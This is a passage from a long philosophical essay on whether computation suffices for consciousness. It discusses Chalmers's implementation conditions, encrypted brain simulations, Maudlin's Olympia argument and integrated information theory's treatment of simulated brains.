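He then shows that this requirement alone is too easy to meet. An object can meet it with just a clock, which goes reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. We can label the clock's states A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and C, D, C, D when it is at 2. Every state then has the right successor, including those that don't occur.

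Automata with inputs are harder to imitate, because their next state depends on the input. But an object that records all its inputs can do it, since each possible history leaves it in a different state, and we can label those states however we like. For example, one machine might output 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine implements the second. By the same reasoning, two people who behaved alike would have the same mental life if each carried a dial and a video camera.

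Chalmers concludes that a single label for the whole system is the wrong way to describe a mind. He divides the state into parts, as the equation for xᵢ(t + 1) did for the lamps, and sets two conditions:

1. Each part of the computation has its own region of the physical system.
2. For every combination of states and inputs, including those that never occur, the physical parts go into the right next states.

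If each cell of the ring can be on or off, there are 16 combinations to check. The relocated ring passes all 16, because its wires carry each cell's state to the correct neighbour. In a rock, we might count a warm corner as "on" and a cold one as "off". To follow the rule, a warm corner 1 would have to go cold while corner 2 became just as warm, then corner 3, and so on. But heat spreads in every direction until all the corners are equally warm.

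Cleverer labels help only if each region records the earlier states of all the regions, so that each history produces a different record. With three regions, these records triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. A system that imitated 86 billion neurons this way would grow by a factor of 86 billion at each step, and by the eighth step the total factor would be more than 10⁸⁰, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

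A relocated brain passes Chalmers's test, because he requires each neuron to have its own region, but it doesn't matter which one. Zuboff's half-brains with cartridges fail the second condition.

### Doubts about the test

Chalmers admits that his conditions are imperfect. The exploding systems would meet them if such systems could exist, though he thinks they shouldn't count. He suggests that each step of the computation may also need a single uniform mechanism behind it, but he doesn't develop the idea.

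Chalmers's first condition may also be too strict. A computer often moves a value to wherever there is free memory and records the new address, so the value has no region of its own. A simulation could therefore fail the condition merely because of how the computer manages its memory. Chalmers suggests a more flexible condition, or a two-stage definition in which the computer implements a more complex automaton that includes the addresses.

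*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) gives up Putnam's strong claim and defends a weaker one, that for a limited time any open system goes through the trace of one run of a program. Maudlin's example of a machine with unused connections makes it more plausible that experience depends only on what actually happens. Bishop's weaker claim is still a problem for that view, because if a trace is enough for experience, the rock has the experience.

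A further objection comes from Shagrir, who argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts that this can happen, for example when a computer runs two intelligent programs. The case is less clear when the two computations use exactly the same parts, as they do in a single logic gate.

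### When 0 and 1 change places

An AND gate has two inputs and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The next table describes an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high.

| Voltages in | Voltage out | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
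| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The third column describes an AND gate and the fourth an OR gate, but the gate itself is the same. In symbols,

x OR y = NOT((NOT x) AND (NOT y))

Like PTP⁻¹ for the scrambled ring, this rule translates, runs the old mechanism, and translates back.

The preprint *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (2023) uses this general kind of ambiguity to argue that human thinking can't be computation. If it were, a computer thinking of one number would also have to be thinking of many others. For example, a computer that stores 5 as 00000101 also stores 250 if 0 is read as 1 and 1 as 0.

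One reply is that the computer's connections to the outside world determine what the string stands for. If the computer counts apples and five apples produce 00000101, the string stands for 5, just as a link to the eyes determined which cell of the ring stood for "top". Another reply is that AND and OR are two names for one pattern of dependence, so someone who thinks experience depends on that pattern need not say that the gate is doing two things.

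An engineer can also recode a circuit physically. To make high voltage mean 0 instead of 1, the engineer must replace every AND gate with an OR gate and every OR gate with an AND gate. The new circuit gives the same answers with different voltages and gates. Anyone who knows about the swap can still read it easily, but other codes are much harder.

### Adding numbers without seeing them

*Homomorphic encryption* is a way of calculating with encrypted values without decrypting them. Cryptographers had wanted for decades a version that could handle any calculation. According to Communications of the ACM, many regard a 2009 paper by Craig Gentry, then a doctoral student at Stanford, as the proof that it could work.

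A toy version needs only remainders. Let the secret key be 101, and encrypt a small number by adding any multiple of 101 to it. Then 3 might become 3 + 5 × 101 = 508, and 4 might become 4 + 2 × 101 = 206. Someone who has never heard of the key can add or multiply these:

508 + 206 = 714

508 × 206 = 104,648

Dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 7 in the first case and 12 in the second, which are the sum and product of 3 and 4. This toy scheme is easy to break. Real schemes use much harder mathematics, and without the key it is practically impossible to tell their encrypted values from random numbers.

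Addition and multiplication are enough to build any logic gate. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then x AND y is xy, and x OR y is x + y − xy. In the mailing-list post *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Resch (2017) applies this to a brain simulation. A programmer writes the simulation as a circuit of gates, turns the gates into additions and multiplications, and replaces these with their encrypted versions. Resch could then send his encrypted brain state to a stranger, who would compute a year of its activity and send back the result without being able to read any of it.

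Nobody is close to running an encrypted brain simulation. Kun reports in *Frequently asked questions about FHE* that the best systems of 2025 for computing on encrypted data took a few seconds to recognise a face, using one powerful graphics processor.

### What encryption keeps of the connections

Suppose we run the ring of lamps in this way. In the original, lamp 3's next state depends on lamp 2. In the encrypted version, the computer works out lamp 3's next number from lamp 2's number, so the same dependence holds.

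The encrypted ring also passes the test that playback failed. If we replace lamp 3's encrypted 0 with an encrypted 1, the decrypted results show two lights going round. Each lamp can have its own region of memory, and every combination of lamps leads to the correct next combination. The encrypted ring seems to meet both of Chalmers's conditions if we may use the key to determine which numbers count as "on". An encrypted brain simulation would meet them in the same way.

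Encryption destroys other features of the pattern. In the original ring, "on" is always the same physical state, a lit lamp. In the toy code, "on" could be 102, 203, 304 or any other number that leaves a remainder of 1. So if a brain returns to an earlier state, the encrypted numbers need not repeat, and similar brain states need not have similar encrypted numbers.

The computer's activity also doesn't follow the brain's rhythm. The computer can't determine whether a simulated neuron has reached its threshold, so it can't skip the neurons that stay silent. It does the same work for every neuron at every step, so an engineer who measured its activity would find the same pattern whether the simulated person was asleep or running for a bus.

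"On" in the encrypted ring is thus a long list of states that look unrelated, much like Putnam's "s1 or s3". But one short rule, the remainder on division by 101, generates the whole list and works for as long as the computer runs. No such rule generates Putnam's list for the rock. So it is fairer to say that the encrypted ring has an order that is hard to see than that the key puts the order there.

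### A key in another galaxy

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a talk to physicists, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a thought experiment he credits to his former student Andy Drucker. An encrypted simulation of someone's brain runs here, while the only copy of the key is in another galaxy. Everyone in our galaxy would see a computer shuffling gibberish. Aaronson asks whether it would still be producing that person's consciousness.

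The case for saying yes is easiest to follow in a much-discussed forum post from October 2025. jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, starts from the assumption that an ordinary digital simulation can be conscious and argues in three steps:

1. Encrypting the simulation makes no difference while the key is beside the computer.
2. Moving the key away, a centimetre at a time, makes no difference.
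3. Destroying the key once it is a light year away makes no difference.

Rejecting any of these steps has an unwelcome consequence. If the first is rejected, a company could encrypt its simulated workers, decrypt only their finished work, and receive thoughtful papers about consciousness from workers who felt nothing. If the second is rejected, experience would either stop at a particular centimetre or fade with distance while the simulated person's behaviour stayed the same, much as in Chalmers's fading argument. If the third is rejected, an experience here would depend on a distant event that has no effect here, and would presumably come back if someone later guessed the key.

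The argument depends mostly on its first step. Someone who thinks that experience needs living tissue can easily reject that step, because they already deny that the unencrypted simulation is conscious. Anyone who accepts that the unencrypted simulation is conscious can reject the step only by naming something that experience needs and encryption removes. The candidates are those just described, such as a fixed physical state for each value or the rhythm of activity. Experience may depend on one of these, but nobody in the debate has given a reason to think so.

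Resch raises a difficulty for the view that an encrypted simulation can carry the same experience, because it seems strange that a mind could know its own states without the key. But people know what they are thinking without reading the firing of their neurons. The encrypted person's thoughts likewise affect one another directly, and only an outsider needs the key to understand them.

jessicata draws a more surprising conclusion. The encrypted person knows what they believe, yet nobody could work this out in a reasonable time from a complete physical description of the universe. So either minds go beyond everything real, or reality has more computing power or more information than physics describes. jessicata favours one of the last two options and infers that strict physicalism is false.

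A commenter on the post objects that the physical state of the air and light determines how a rainbow looks, even if no outsider could calculate its appearance efficiently. The objection seems right. Similarly, the product of two large primes determines what those primes are, although nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. jessicata replies that the person has direct access to their own beliefs, so the work of producing those beliefs must happen somewhere. But the encrypted computer does that work. Nobody has done the decoding, and the person's beliefs don't depend on it.

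### Reasons to say no

In his talk, Aaronson speculates that a conscious system must continually and irreversibly amplify microscopic events into large, lasting records. An encrypted simulation might then not be conscious, because the microscopic events in the computer would not be encrypted. If the simulation depended on them, they would leak information about it.

This answer denies experience to much more than encrypted simulations. An unencrypted simulation on an ordinary computer would also lack experience if engineers could copy it exactly and predict it except for random noise, even if it begged for its life. Aaronson accepts this, and also that we might have to look billions of years ahead to know whether a record was irreversible. He says he has no independent argument for the idea that he would call convincing. It appeals to him because it keeps him from having to grant experience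 first to encrypted simulations, then to giant lookup tables that nobody consults, and finally to accept the physicist Max Tegmark's suggestion that a simulation need only exist as mathematics.

Aaronson's later blog post, *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, describes a case from the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key used to encrypt them, but not the secret key to decrypt them. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the simulation with the public key, and has it read the emails. If the encrypted Alice has experiences, she sees the emails in plain text. She can't tell anyone outside what they say, because getting the answer out would take as long as breaking the encryption.

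In a comment on that post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that Alice should expect to experience nothing. On Kosoy's theory, the universe runs a program only if its physical history would have been different had the program given different outputs, as judged by Alice's own knowledge of physics and mathematics. Alice can't predict how her encrypted thoughts would affect the computer's states, so the program isn't running by that standard. Kosoy allows that the answer might change if Alice knew the secret key or could work it out. Two runs with identical physical steps could therefore differ in experience depending on what Alice could calculate, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that experience depends on the process itself.

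Another commenter suggests that the encrypted person exists relative to anyone inside the encryption but not relative to us. This avoids choosing between yes and no, but it leaves no plain answer to whether someone in the computer is in pain.

### One ciphertext and two keys

Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, attack the assumption that a simulation can be conscious in the way the original person is. They construct an encrypted input that decrypts in two ways. With one key, a simulated person hears someone ask for their name, and with the other, the person watches a cat play with yarn. The computer runs only once, so if a simulation has the experience that its decoded behaviour suggests, that run would have to be two different experiences. They conclude that nobody can simulate a particular person's consciousness.

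Their example uses the keys 5 and 7, which are small enough to follow by hand. Dividing 17 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, and dividing it by 7 leaves 3. For 11, the remainders are 1 and 4. The sum of 17 and 11 is 28, which leaves 3 and 0. The holder of key 5 gets the 3 by adding 2 and 1. The holder of key 7 adds 3 and 4 and gets 0, because numbers under that key start again from 0 when they reach 7.

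Wegloop and Vach consider the reply that the run produces both experiences. They answer that many ordinary physical processes would then produce huge numbers of experiences, so nobody could simulate a chosen one. But their own example supports the reply. There are 5 × 7 = 35 possible pairs of remainders, and each number from 0 to 34 has a different pair, so 17 can represent both messages with no capacity left over. Whoever constructed that number encoded two messages in it, and the computer does two sums at once. Chalmers allows that a computer running two programs might support two minds.

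A second meaning is very unlikely to turn up by accident. Suppose that a key has 256 bits, and that only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of the right length describes an orderly stretch of brain activity. If wrong keys decode to random strings, the expected number that give an orderly result is at most

2²⁵⁶ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁷⁴⁴

which is practically zero.

The result is different if the key can be as long as the message. Take the string 0110 and a key that marks which digits to flip. The key 0110 turns it into 0000, the key 1001 turns it into 1111, and other keys turn it into each of the other 14 strings of that length. The string then gives no information about which message is correct, because all the order comes from the key. Putnam's list for the rock is a key of this kind, since it needs another entry for every minute the rock lies there.

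## Maudlin's machine and the connections that are never used

The ring of four cells has four wires. Suppose a surgeon scatters the cells and reconnects only three of the wires, from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. A dot that starts in cell 1 still reaches cell 4 at tick 3. The missing wire, from 4 back to 1, would not have carried the dot until tick 4. If an experience lasts only from tick 0 to tick 3, does it need that wire?

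By Chalmers's test, the ring no longer runs the same computation. Without the wire, cell 1 never comes on, so the ring goes into the right next state for only 8 of the 16 combinations of on and off. Yet nothing that happens between tick 0 and tick 3 has changed. The same problem arises for brains, because at any moment many of their connections carry no signal. Anyone who thinks a scrambled brain keeps its experience as long as it keeps the connections that matter has to say whether those include the idle ones.

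In *Computation and Consciousness*, the philosopher Maudlin (1989) used this question to argue that running a program can't be enough for experience.

### Three claims about experience

Maudlin's target is the computational theory of consciousness, on which a machine has an experience because of the program it runs. His argument uses three claims:

1. **Sufficiency.** For each kind of experience, there is some program and some input such that any machine has the experience while it runs that program on that input.
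2. **Necessity.** A system can have the experience only if it is carrying out a computation that is not trivial.
3. **Activity.** What a system experiences at a given time depends entirely on its physical activity at that time.

The first two claims come from the computational theory. Without the second, a system with no interesting computational structure could be conscious, and computation would not be essential. Maudlin calls the third the *supervenience thesis*. He supports it by pointing out that experiences happen at particular times, such as a toothache at 12:05, and that stimulating part of the brain can produce a pain or a visual experience at the moment of stimulation. He needs only one consequence of the thesis, which is that an inert object can't create, remove or change an experience if it never interacts with the system.

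Maudlin imagines a computer that completes one cycle every thousand years and spends the other 999 years in pieces, with its parts far apart. He finds it very odd that such a machine could have an experience, but he sees no way to turn the oddness into an objection, and his argument does not appeal to it. He also does not rely on Putnam's rock. Klein's *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* explains that Maudlin assumes a demand for counterfactual connections is enough to exclude cases like the rock.

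### A machine built for one run

Maudlin asks how little a machine could do and still run a given program. He starts with an ordinary clockwork machine called Klara, whose memory is a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. In a small version of the argument, Klara follows two rules:

- If the trough is full, drain it and move two troughs to the right.
- If the trough is empty, fill it and move one trough to the left.

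A serious program would also need internal states to determine which rules apply, but this example omits them. Suppose there are six troughs and only trough 2 is full. Klara starts there, drains it and moves to trough 4. It fills that trough, moves to trough 3, fills that one too, and returns to trough 2. Because trough 2 is now empty, Klara fills it, and the run ends after four steps.

The troughs need not stand in numerical order. If someone shuffles them, Klara can use a map to find trough 4. This is addressing, and it works whatever the troughs contain. Two troughs can even act as a single trough in two places, if a pipe joins them so that they fill and empty together.

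Maudlin uses this freedom to put the troughs in the order Klara visits them on one particular run. In the small version the order is 2, 4, 3, 2, so trough 2 needs a duplicate at the end of the row. Klara would now move along the row from left to right.

A much simpler device can do the same. An arm with a hose travels along the row, opens the drain at the first place and fills the troughs at the other three. Maudlin calls this machine Olympia, after a character in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*. So far it computes nothing of interest, because the arm makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain. Troughs 2, 3 and 4 can each be full or empty, and in only one of these eight arrangements does the arm do what Klara would do.

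Maudlin therefore adds copies of Klara as backups. The small version has one, which waits at the third place with a wooden block between its gears. A chain joins the block to a float in trough 3. A latch holds the float down until the arm arrives and releases it. The float then stays down if the trough is empty, but if the trough is full it rises, and the chain pulls out the block and stops the arm. The copy then carries on as Klara would have done.

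Maudlin also describes a way to disable a backup without touching it. Someone hangs a thin piece of metal between its gears, so that they would jam if the block ever came out. The table shows what each version does:

| Trough 3 at the start | Klara | Arm alone | Arm with backup | Arm with jammed backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Drain 2, fill 4, fill 3, fill 2 | The same | The same | The same |
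| Full | Drain 2, fill 4, drain 3, fill 5 | Drain 2, fill 4, leave 3 full, fill 2 | Drain 2, fill 4, drain 3, fill 5 | Drain 2, fill 4, stop |

With one backup, Olympia does what Klara would do for two of the eight fillings. Backups at the first two places would cover the other six. Maudlin's complete machine has a copy for every step, and one more to continue after the arm has finished. He counts Olympia as in a given state if a running copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is over the trough that goes with it. By this definition, Olympia goes through the same states as Klara on every possible tape, and therefore runs Klara's program.

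### How the contradiction follows

Suppose that some program produces a toothache, and that someone builds a complete Olympia to run it on the right tape.

1. With its backups working, Olympia runs the program. By the sufficiency claim, it has a toothache.
2. With its backups jammed, Olympia no longer runs the program. What remains is an arm that goes through a fixed routine, so by the necessity claim there is no toothache.
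3. In both runs the arm moves and the water flows in exactly the same way, and the backups do nothing. By the activity claim, there is a toothache in both runs or in neither.

These three results can't all be true, so at least one of the claims is false. Maudlin keeps the activity claim and gives up the claim that running a certain kind of program is sufficient for experience, though he allows that it may still be necessary.

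The second step needs some care because the jammed machine still responds to the tape a little. In the last column of the table, it stops when trough 3 is full. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) uses this to reply to Maudlin. It distinguishes a machine that checks at every step whether the run has departed from its expected course from one that only replays the right activity. The machine that checks might be conscious even with its backups disconnected.

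Maudlin has another version of the case that avoids this reply. The chains rust until they would break if anything pulled them. If trough 3 were then full, the float would rise, but the chain would break and the arm would keep moving. Olympia now only replays a fixed sequence, yet its activity on the expected tape is unchanged. The reply therefore makes experience depend on the unused chains instead of the unused backups.

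### Did the tape cause anything?

In *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), Barnes argues that Olympia doesn't meet the conditions for computing, because the input to a computation must be an active cause of what the machine does. Klara moves from trough 4 to trough 3 because it finds trough 4 empty, but Olympia's arm moves to the next place whether the last trough was full or empty. If Barnes is right, the first step of the contradiction fails, and the sufficiency claim doesn't imply that Olympia has a toothache.

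This is a reasonable complaint about the arm, but it doesn't settle whether idle connections matter in a brain. Light from a red car does cause activity in the visual cortex, even though many synapses there carry no signals at the time. Barnes's condition doesn't settle Gidon, Aru and Larkum's idle clamp case either, because the green light still causes the neurons to fire.

### Running a program on some inputs only

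Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, accepts that experience depends on activity but proposes a different account of what it takes to run a program. A *disposition* is a tendency a thing has even when nothing triggers it, as a glass is fragile while it stands on a shelf. On Klein's account, the activity of computing consists of changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. A system can therefore run a program on some inputs and not on others, and it needs no extra structure for the inputs it never gets.

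This gives a sensible result for the ring with three wires. From tick 0 to tick 3, each cell that comes on does so in response to the cell before it, so the ring runs its rule for that long. The four lamps on timers do not run it, because lamp 2 has no tendency to respond to lamp 1.

Klein later argued that Olympia is a different kind of computer from Klara. Alan Turing described *O-machines*, which can get certain answers in one step from an "oracle" without working them out. In *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, Klein counts machines that merely reproduce a planned series of changes as O-machines, even if they would behave like an ordinary Turing machine on other inputs. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) argues that because Olympia's oracle contains the output of a computation, reading it out shouldn't count as the sort of computation on which consciousness might depend.

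In *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, Bartlett (2012) argues that Klein's earlier defense of computationalism fails. According to Bartlett, computationalists face a dilemma: if they don't require counterfactual connections, even a pail of water may compute enough to have a mind, but if they do, experience seems to depend on more than activity.

A single neuron shows how hard it is to avoid both problems. Suppose it fires when its input reaches 1, and in a certain run the input is 1.2. Altering the neuron so that it would also fire at 0.8 makes no difference to its activity in this run. If the change affects the experience, then the experience depends on more than the activity that occurs. If it doesn't, we could go on removing responses that aren't used in the run until the neuron fires at set times whatever signals it gets, which would be playback.

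The best position may lie between these extremes. On this view, idle connections don't count, but each connection in use must be one where a different signal would have had a different effect. This excludes the lamps on timers and permits the ring with three wires. Experience would still depend partly on what would have happened with different signals, but only at the connections in use.

### Does experience depend only on activity?

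Anyone who wants idle connections to matter can reject the activity claim. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) include the problem in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a survey of objections to digital consciousness. They describe it as a conflict between computation, which depends on counterfactuals, and consciousness, which seems not to.

Maudlin argues that the conflict remains because a difference in what would have happened need not be a difference in physical activity. His example is a pinball machine. If we remove some pins that the ball never reaches, the ball follows the same path, and a physicist would explain the path in the same way. Removing the pins changes only the paths that other balls might have taken.

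He also applies the point to a brain. Suppose a machine records the activity of every neuron during two periods, and the recordings match exactly. Researchers would conclude that the person had the same experience twice. A computationalist would first have to ask whether a synapse had been cut between the two periods, even one that carried no signal in either.

This example is less damaging than Maudlin suggests. He accepts that infinitely many programs might make a system conscious, so a brain with one synapse fewer may be running another of them. Olympia is a harder case, because jamming the backups removes almost the whole program. In the small version with three backups, suppose the chains rust through one at a time, beginning with the third. The number of fillings that Olympia handles correctly falls from 8 to 7, then to 5, then to 1. If a toothache faded with these numbers, it would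 fade without any change in what the machine did. Chalmers's fading argument can't rule this out, because the machine's organisation changes as the chains rust.

But Maudlin's evidence for the activity claim is also limited. Stimulating a brain produces pain at that moment, which shows that activity matters. It doesn't show that only activity matters, because every brain ever stimulated also had its idle connections in place. The evidence fits equally well with the view that experience depends on both present activity and present structure, as integrated information theory holds. Maudlin would reply that nobody has explained how a piece of metal that touches nothing could end an experience such as a toothache.

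*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* offers a recent way to count idle connections without accepting that Olympia is conscious. It distinguishes between implementing a computation and intrinsically realising it. For intrinsic realisation, each state in the computation must correspond to a real difference within the system that affects how it behaves, not to a grouping that an observer chose. Olympia probably fails this standard, because an arm over a trough and a set of turning gears count as one state only by Maudlin's definition. An idle synapse would count, because it belongs to a neuron whose states are already real differences in the brain, and because the paper requires the right transitions across a range of inputs and disturbances, not just in one run. So anyone who adopts this view must accept that cutting an idle synapse changes something relevant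 to experience, however slightly.

Stricter conditions can exclude too much. Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, discuss Derek Shiller's proposal that the parts of a computing system must play their roles through their own causal powers and keep their identities over time. Olympia might well fail this requirement, since its job passes from the arm to one copy of Klara or another. But Shiller argues that conventional computers fail it too, and Dung and Kersten object that a general account of computation has to include laptops.

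### Causes instead of computations

Maudlin himself responds that computation is the wrong thing to look at. He describes increasingly abstract views of what matters in a brain. It could be electrochemical activity in living cells, the same pattern of electrical activity in silicon, or the same pattern of causes in any material, such as pulses of water in pipes. On the most abstract view, only the flow of information matters, and this needs no physical process between two points. For example, a slack chain transmits information about a trough because it would have pulled out the block if the water level had been different.

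Olympia is a counterexample only to the most abstract view. Someone who thinks experience depends on the pattern of causes can say the backups are irrelevant because they cause nothing during the run. This view is still functionalist, since the pattern could occur in many materials. In *Non-Computational Functionalism*, Piccinini (2018) defends the general possibility that the mind, including experience, is functional without being wholly computational.

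Maudlin does not conclude that counterfactual connections are irrelevant. He says that Zuboff's cartridges destroy the program by cutting the causal links between neurons, and that Olympia shows a program isn't enough without active causes. A system with a mind may need both a program and active causes, with the activity itself supporting the counterfactual connections. This fits the middle position on Klein's proposal, in which the connections in use would also have responded differently to a different signal.

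### Two ways to rearrange a memory

Olympia is suspicious because whoever built it had already worked out one run and arranged the troughs to fit, so its arm handles only one of the eight fillings. The order of the troughs isn't the problem, since Klara's troughs can be in the same order and, with a map, Klara still handles all eight. For a run of a thousand steps, Olympia would need a thousand places in the row and 1,001 copies of Klara, even if the run used only three different troughs. A relocated ring needs nothing extra for a longer run.

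A surgeon who scatters a brain and reconnects every fibre, used or unused, therefore avoids the dispute about idle connections, because they are all still there. But Maudlin's activity claim doesn't guarantee that the experience stays the same. It applies only when the physical activity is exactly the same, and in a scattered brain signals travel along longer paths to different places. Concluding that the experience stays the same requires the stronger claim that experience depends on the pattern of causes, wherever those causes are. Maudlin says that his argument neither supports this claim nor counts against it.

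Lehar has another reason to count the idle wires. His scrambled block represents space because its voxels could shift, turn or resize what they represent. When someone looks at a block that isn't moving, the wires that would carry those changes may be idle. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* describes a similar case, a grid of switches piled in a heap and joined by tangled wires. An observer watching the switches learns little about which of them are neighbours, because the grid isn't visible. If idle wires don't count, a motionless scrambled block has a colour for each voxel but nothing to make two voxels neighbours, unless the voxels keep signalling to one another while the scene stays still.

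## A brain simulated on a digital computer

A computer that simulates a brain represents neurons and synapses as numbers in memory, with no wires, active or idle, between the simulated neurons. Suppose that in the brain, neuron A excites neuron B through a synapse. The computer stores a 1 at address 40 to record that A has just fired. It stores the strength of the synapse, 0.6, at address 2,000, and B's voltage, 0.5, at address 900. The processor fetches the first two numbers and multiplies them, then fetches the third and adds it, which gives 1.1. If B's threshold is 1, the processor records that B fires and moves on to the next synapse.

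B still depends on A. If someone had changed the 1 at address 40 to a 0 before the processor read it, the total would have been 0.5 and B would not have fired. But because the computer uses addressing, the stored numbers never act on one another directly, and one processor computes the effect of every simulated synapse. The computer may have kept the connection, because it has kept the dependence, or it may only contain a description of the connection, as a timetable describes a train service.

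If having the same experience only requires that a brain's parts depend on one another in the same way, then a simulated brain is a brain scattered in an unusual way. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what a physical connection between the parts provides that reading a number from memory does not. Integrated information theory has the most developed explanation.

### A measure of being one system

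Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from five features that they think every experience has. An experience exists for the one who has it, is specific, is a single whole, has definite borders, and has a structure. Someone who wakes up in a white bedroom, for example, sees one scene rather than separate left and right halves.

They then look for a physical counterpart to each feature. They hold that to exist physically is to have *cause–effect power*, the ability to affect things and be affected by them. The physical basis of an experience must have this power over itself, as a single whole with definite borders. To measure this power, they start with a table of the probability of every next state given every present state. An engineer could fill in the table by putting the system into each state in turn and observing what follows.

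Two lamps, A and B, are enough to show how the measure works. At every tick, each lamp takes on the state that the other had. Both are now on, so both will certainly be on at the next tick. If we average over all four possible starting states, the probability that both will be on is only ¼. The theory measures the difference that the present state makes as

1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2

The first number is the probability of the next state given the present one. It would be below 1 if the lamps were unreliable.

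To find out whether the two lamps form one system, we cut a connection by replacing its signals with coin tosses and see how far the probability falls. Cutting both connections lowers it from 1 to ¼, a loss of 2, while cutting only one lowers it to ½, a loss of 1. The theory uses the cut with the smallest loss per connection. Here the loss is 1 per connection either way, and the theory breaks the tie by using the cut with the larger total loss. The same calculation for the lamps' past gives the same result, so the pair's *integrated information*, written φ, is 2.

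Now suppose we remove the wire from B to A, so that A keeps its own state while B still copies A. B no longer affects A, so cutting B's influence on A changes nothing, and φ is 0. A system has a φ above 0 only if every part can affect every other part, at least indirectly.

Many overlapping sets of parts can pass this test, so Albantakis and colleagues add a rule called *exclusion*, under which only the set with the highest φ has an experience. They call this set a *complex*. In one of their examples, three unreliable units together have a φ of 0.13, two of them have 0.17, and one of those two has 0.06 by itself. The pair is the complex, so neither the trio nor the single unit has an experience. The same rule determines whether the units are neurons, groups of neurons or molecules, and whether a step lasts a millisecond or a second.

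After finding the complex, the next step in the theory is to work out which causes and effects each group of units within it has, and how these overlap. Albantakis and colleagues identify the experience with the resulting structure. The structure's form accounts for what the experience is like, and Φ, a total over the whole structure, measures how much experience there is.

### Wires and processors

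None of these calculations uses distance. If someone moves the two lamps to different cities and lengthens the wires, the table of probabilities stays the same. The scrambled ring of four cells also has the same table as the original ring, with different labels for the places. So on this theory, unlike on electromagnetic theories, moving the parts doesn't change the experience.

Devices on long wires can make connected neurons appear unconnected, because when we calculate φ for some of a system's parts, we treat everything else as fixed. Suppose a device on the wire between two scattered neurons holds each signal for 9 milliseconds. Over a step of 1 millisecond, the receiving neuron responds only to the device, so the two neurons appear unconnected if we leave the device out. The connection reappears if we use a step of 10 milliseconds and count each device as part of the neuron it serves.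 The theory uses the grouping and step that give the highest φ, so the scattered brain keeps its experience if grouping neurons with their own devices still gives the highest φ.

Suppose a program stores the states of lamps A and B at two addresses and swaps them in every round. Between the processor's visits, each memory cell keeps its value. Over a short step, neither cell affects the other, so φ for the two cells is 0.

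We could use a longer step, as we did for the scattered neurons, so that the number for B depends on the number for A over a whole round. But a delay device can belong to one neuron because it serves only one connection, whereas the processor serves every connection in the simulation and would have to belong to every neuron at once. Albantakis and colleagues also require each unit to be irreducible in itself, because otherwise a clever grouping could "make something out of nothing".

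### Four gates and 117 gates

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, compared a small network of logic gates with a simple computer that simulates it. The computer stores its program in memory, as ordinary computers do. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) summarises the results:

| | Network | Computer that simulates it |
|---|---|---|
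| Logic gates | 4 | 117 |
| φ of the whole | Above 0 | 0 |
| What forms a complex | All four gates together | Small parts, such as memory registers and the clock |

The computer does everything the network does, but the cause-and-effect structures in its registers and clock are unrelated to the network's and would be the same whichever network it simulated. If the theory is right, the network's four gates have some minimal experience that the computer's 117 gates do not reproduce.

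A computer's clock can give the whole machine a φ of 0. If the clock times every gate but no gate affects the clock, a cut that stops the gates from affecting the clock changes nothing, as when B could no longer affect A. Leaving out the clock would raise φ above 0 only if the remaining gates formed one system. Koch, in *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, gives a more general reason why they would not. The components of ordinary computers have few connections, and their inputs and outputs overlap little.

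Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer might simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brains, without having our experience. They show that the result doesn't depend on what the simulated network does. But nobody can calculate φ for a real processor, because there are too many sets of parts to compare. Even 117 gates have 2¹¹⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁵, subsets. The conclusion about brain simulations therefore relies on real computers having the same kind of wiring as the small computer they analysed, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

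Under the theory, a silicon brain could be conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says it would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were very similar to ours. Koch likewise thinks that hardware built to mimic the wiring of neurons could have a lot of integrated information. Two machines could therefore be made of the same kind of chip material and behave the same way, but only the one with a physical connection for every synapse would share the brain's experience. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* therefore distinguishes the theory from both computational functionalism and biological naturalism.

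*AI and Consciousness* describes the theory as potentially very liberal about machine consciousness, since it implies that some current AI systems are already at least slightly conscious. Koch's view is closer to this than it sounds, because he also allows computers a tiny, fragmented amount of cause–effect power. In a brain simulation, any resulting experience would belong to pieces of hardware such as a register, not to the simulated person.

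### Why a grid might feel like space

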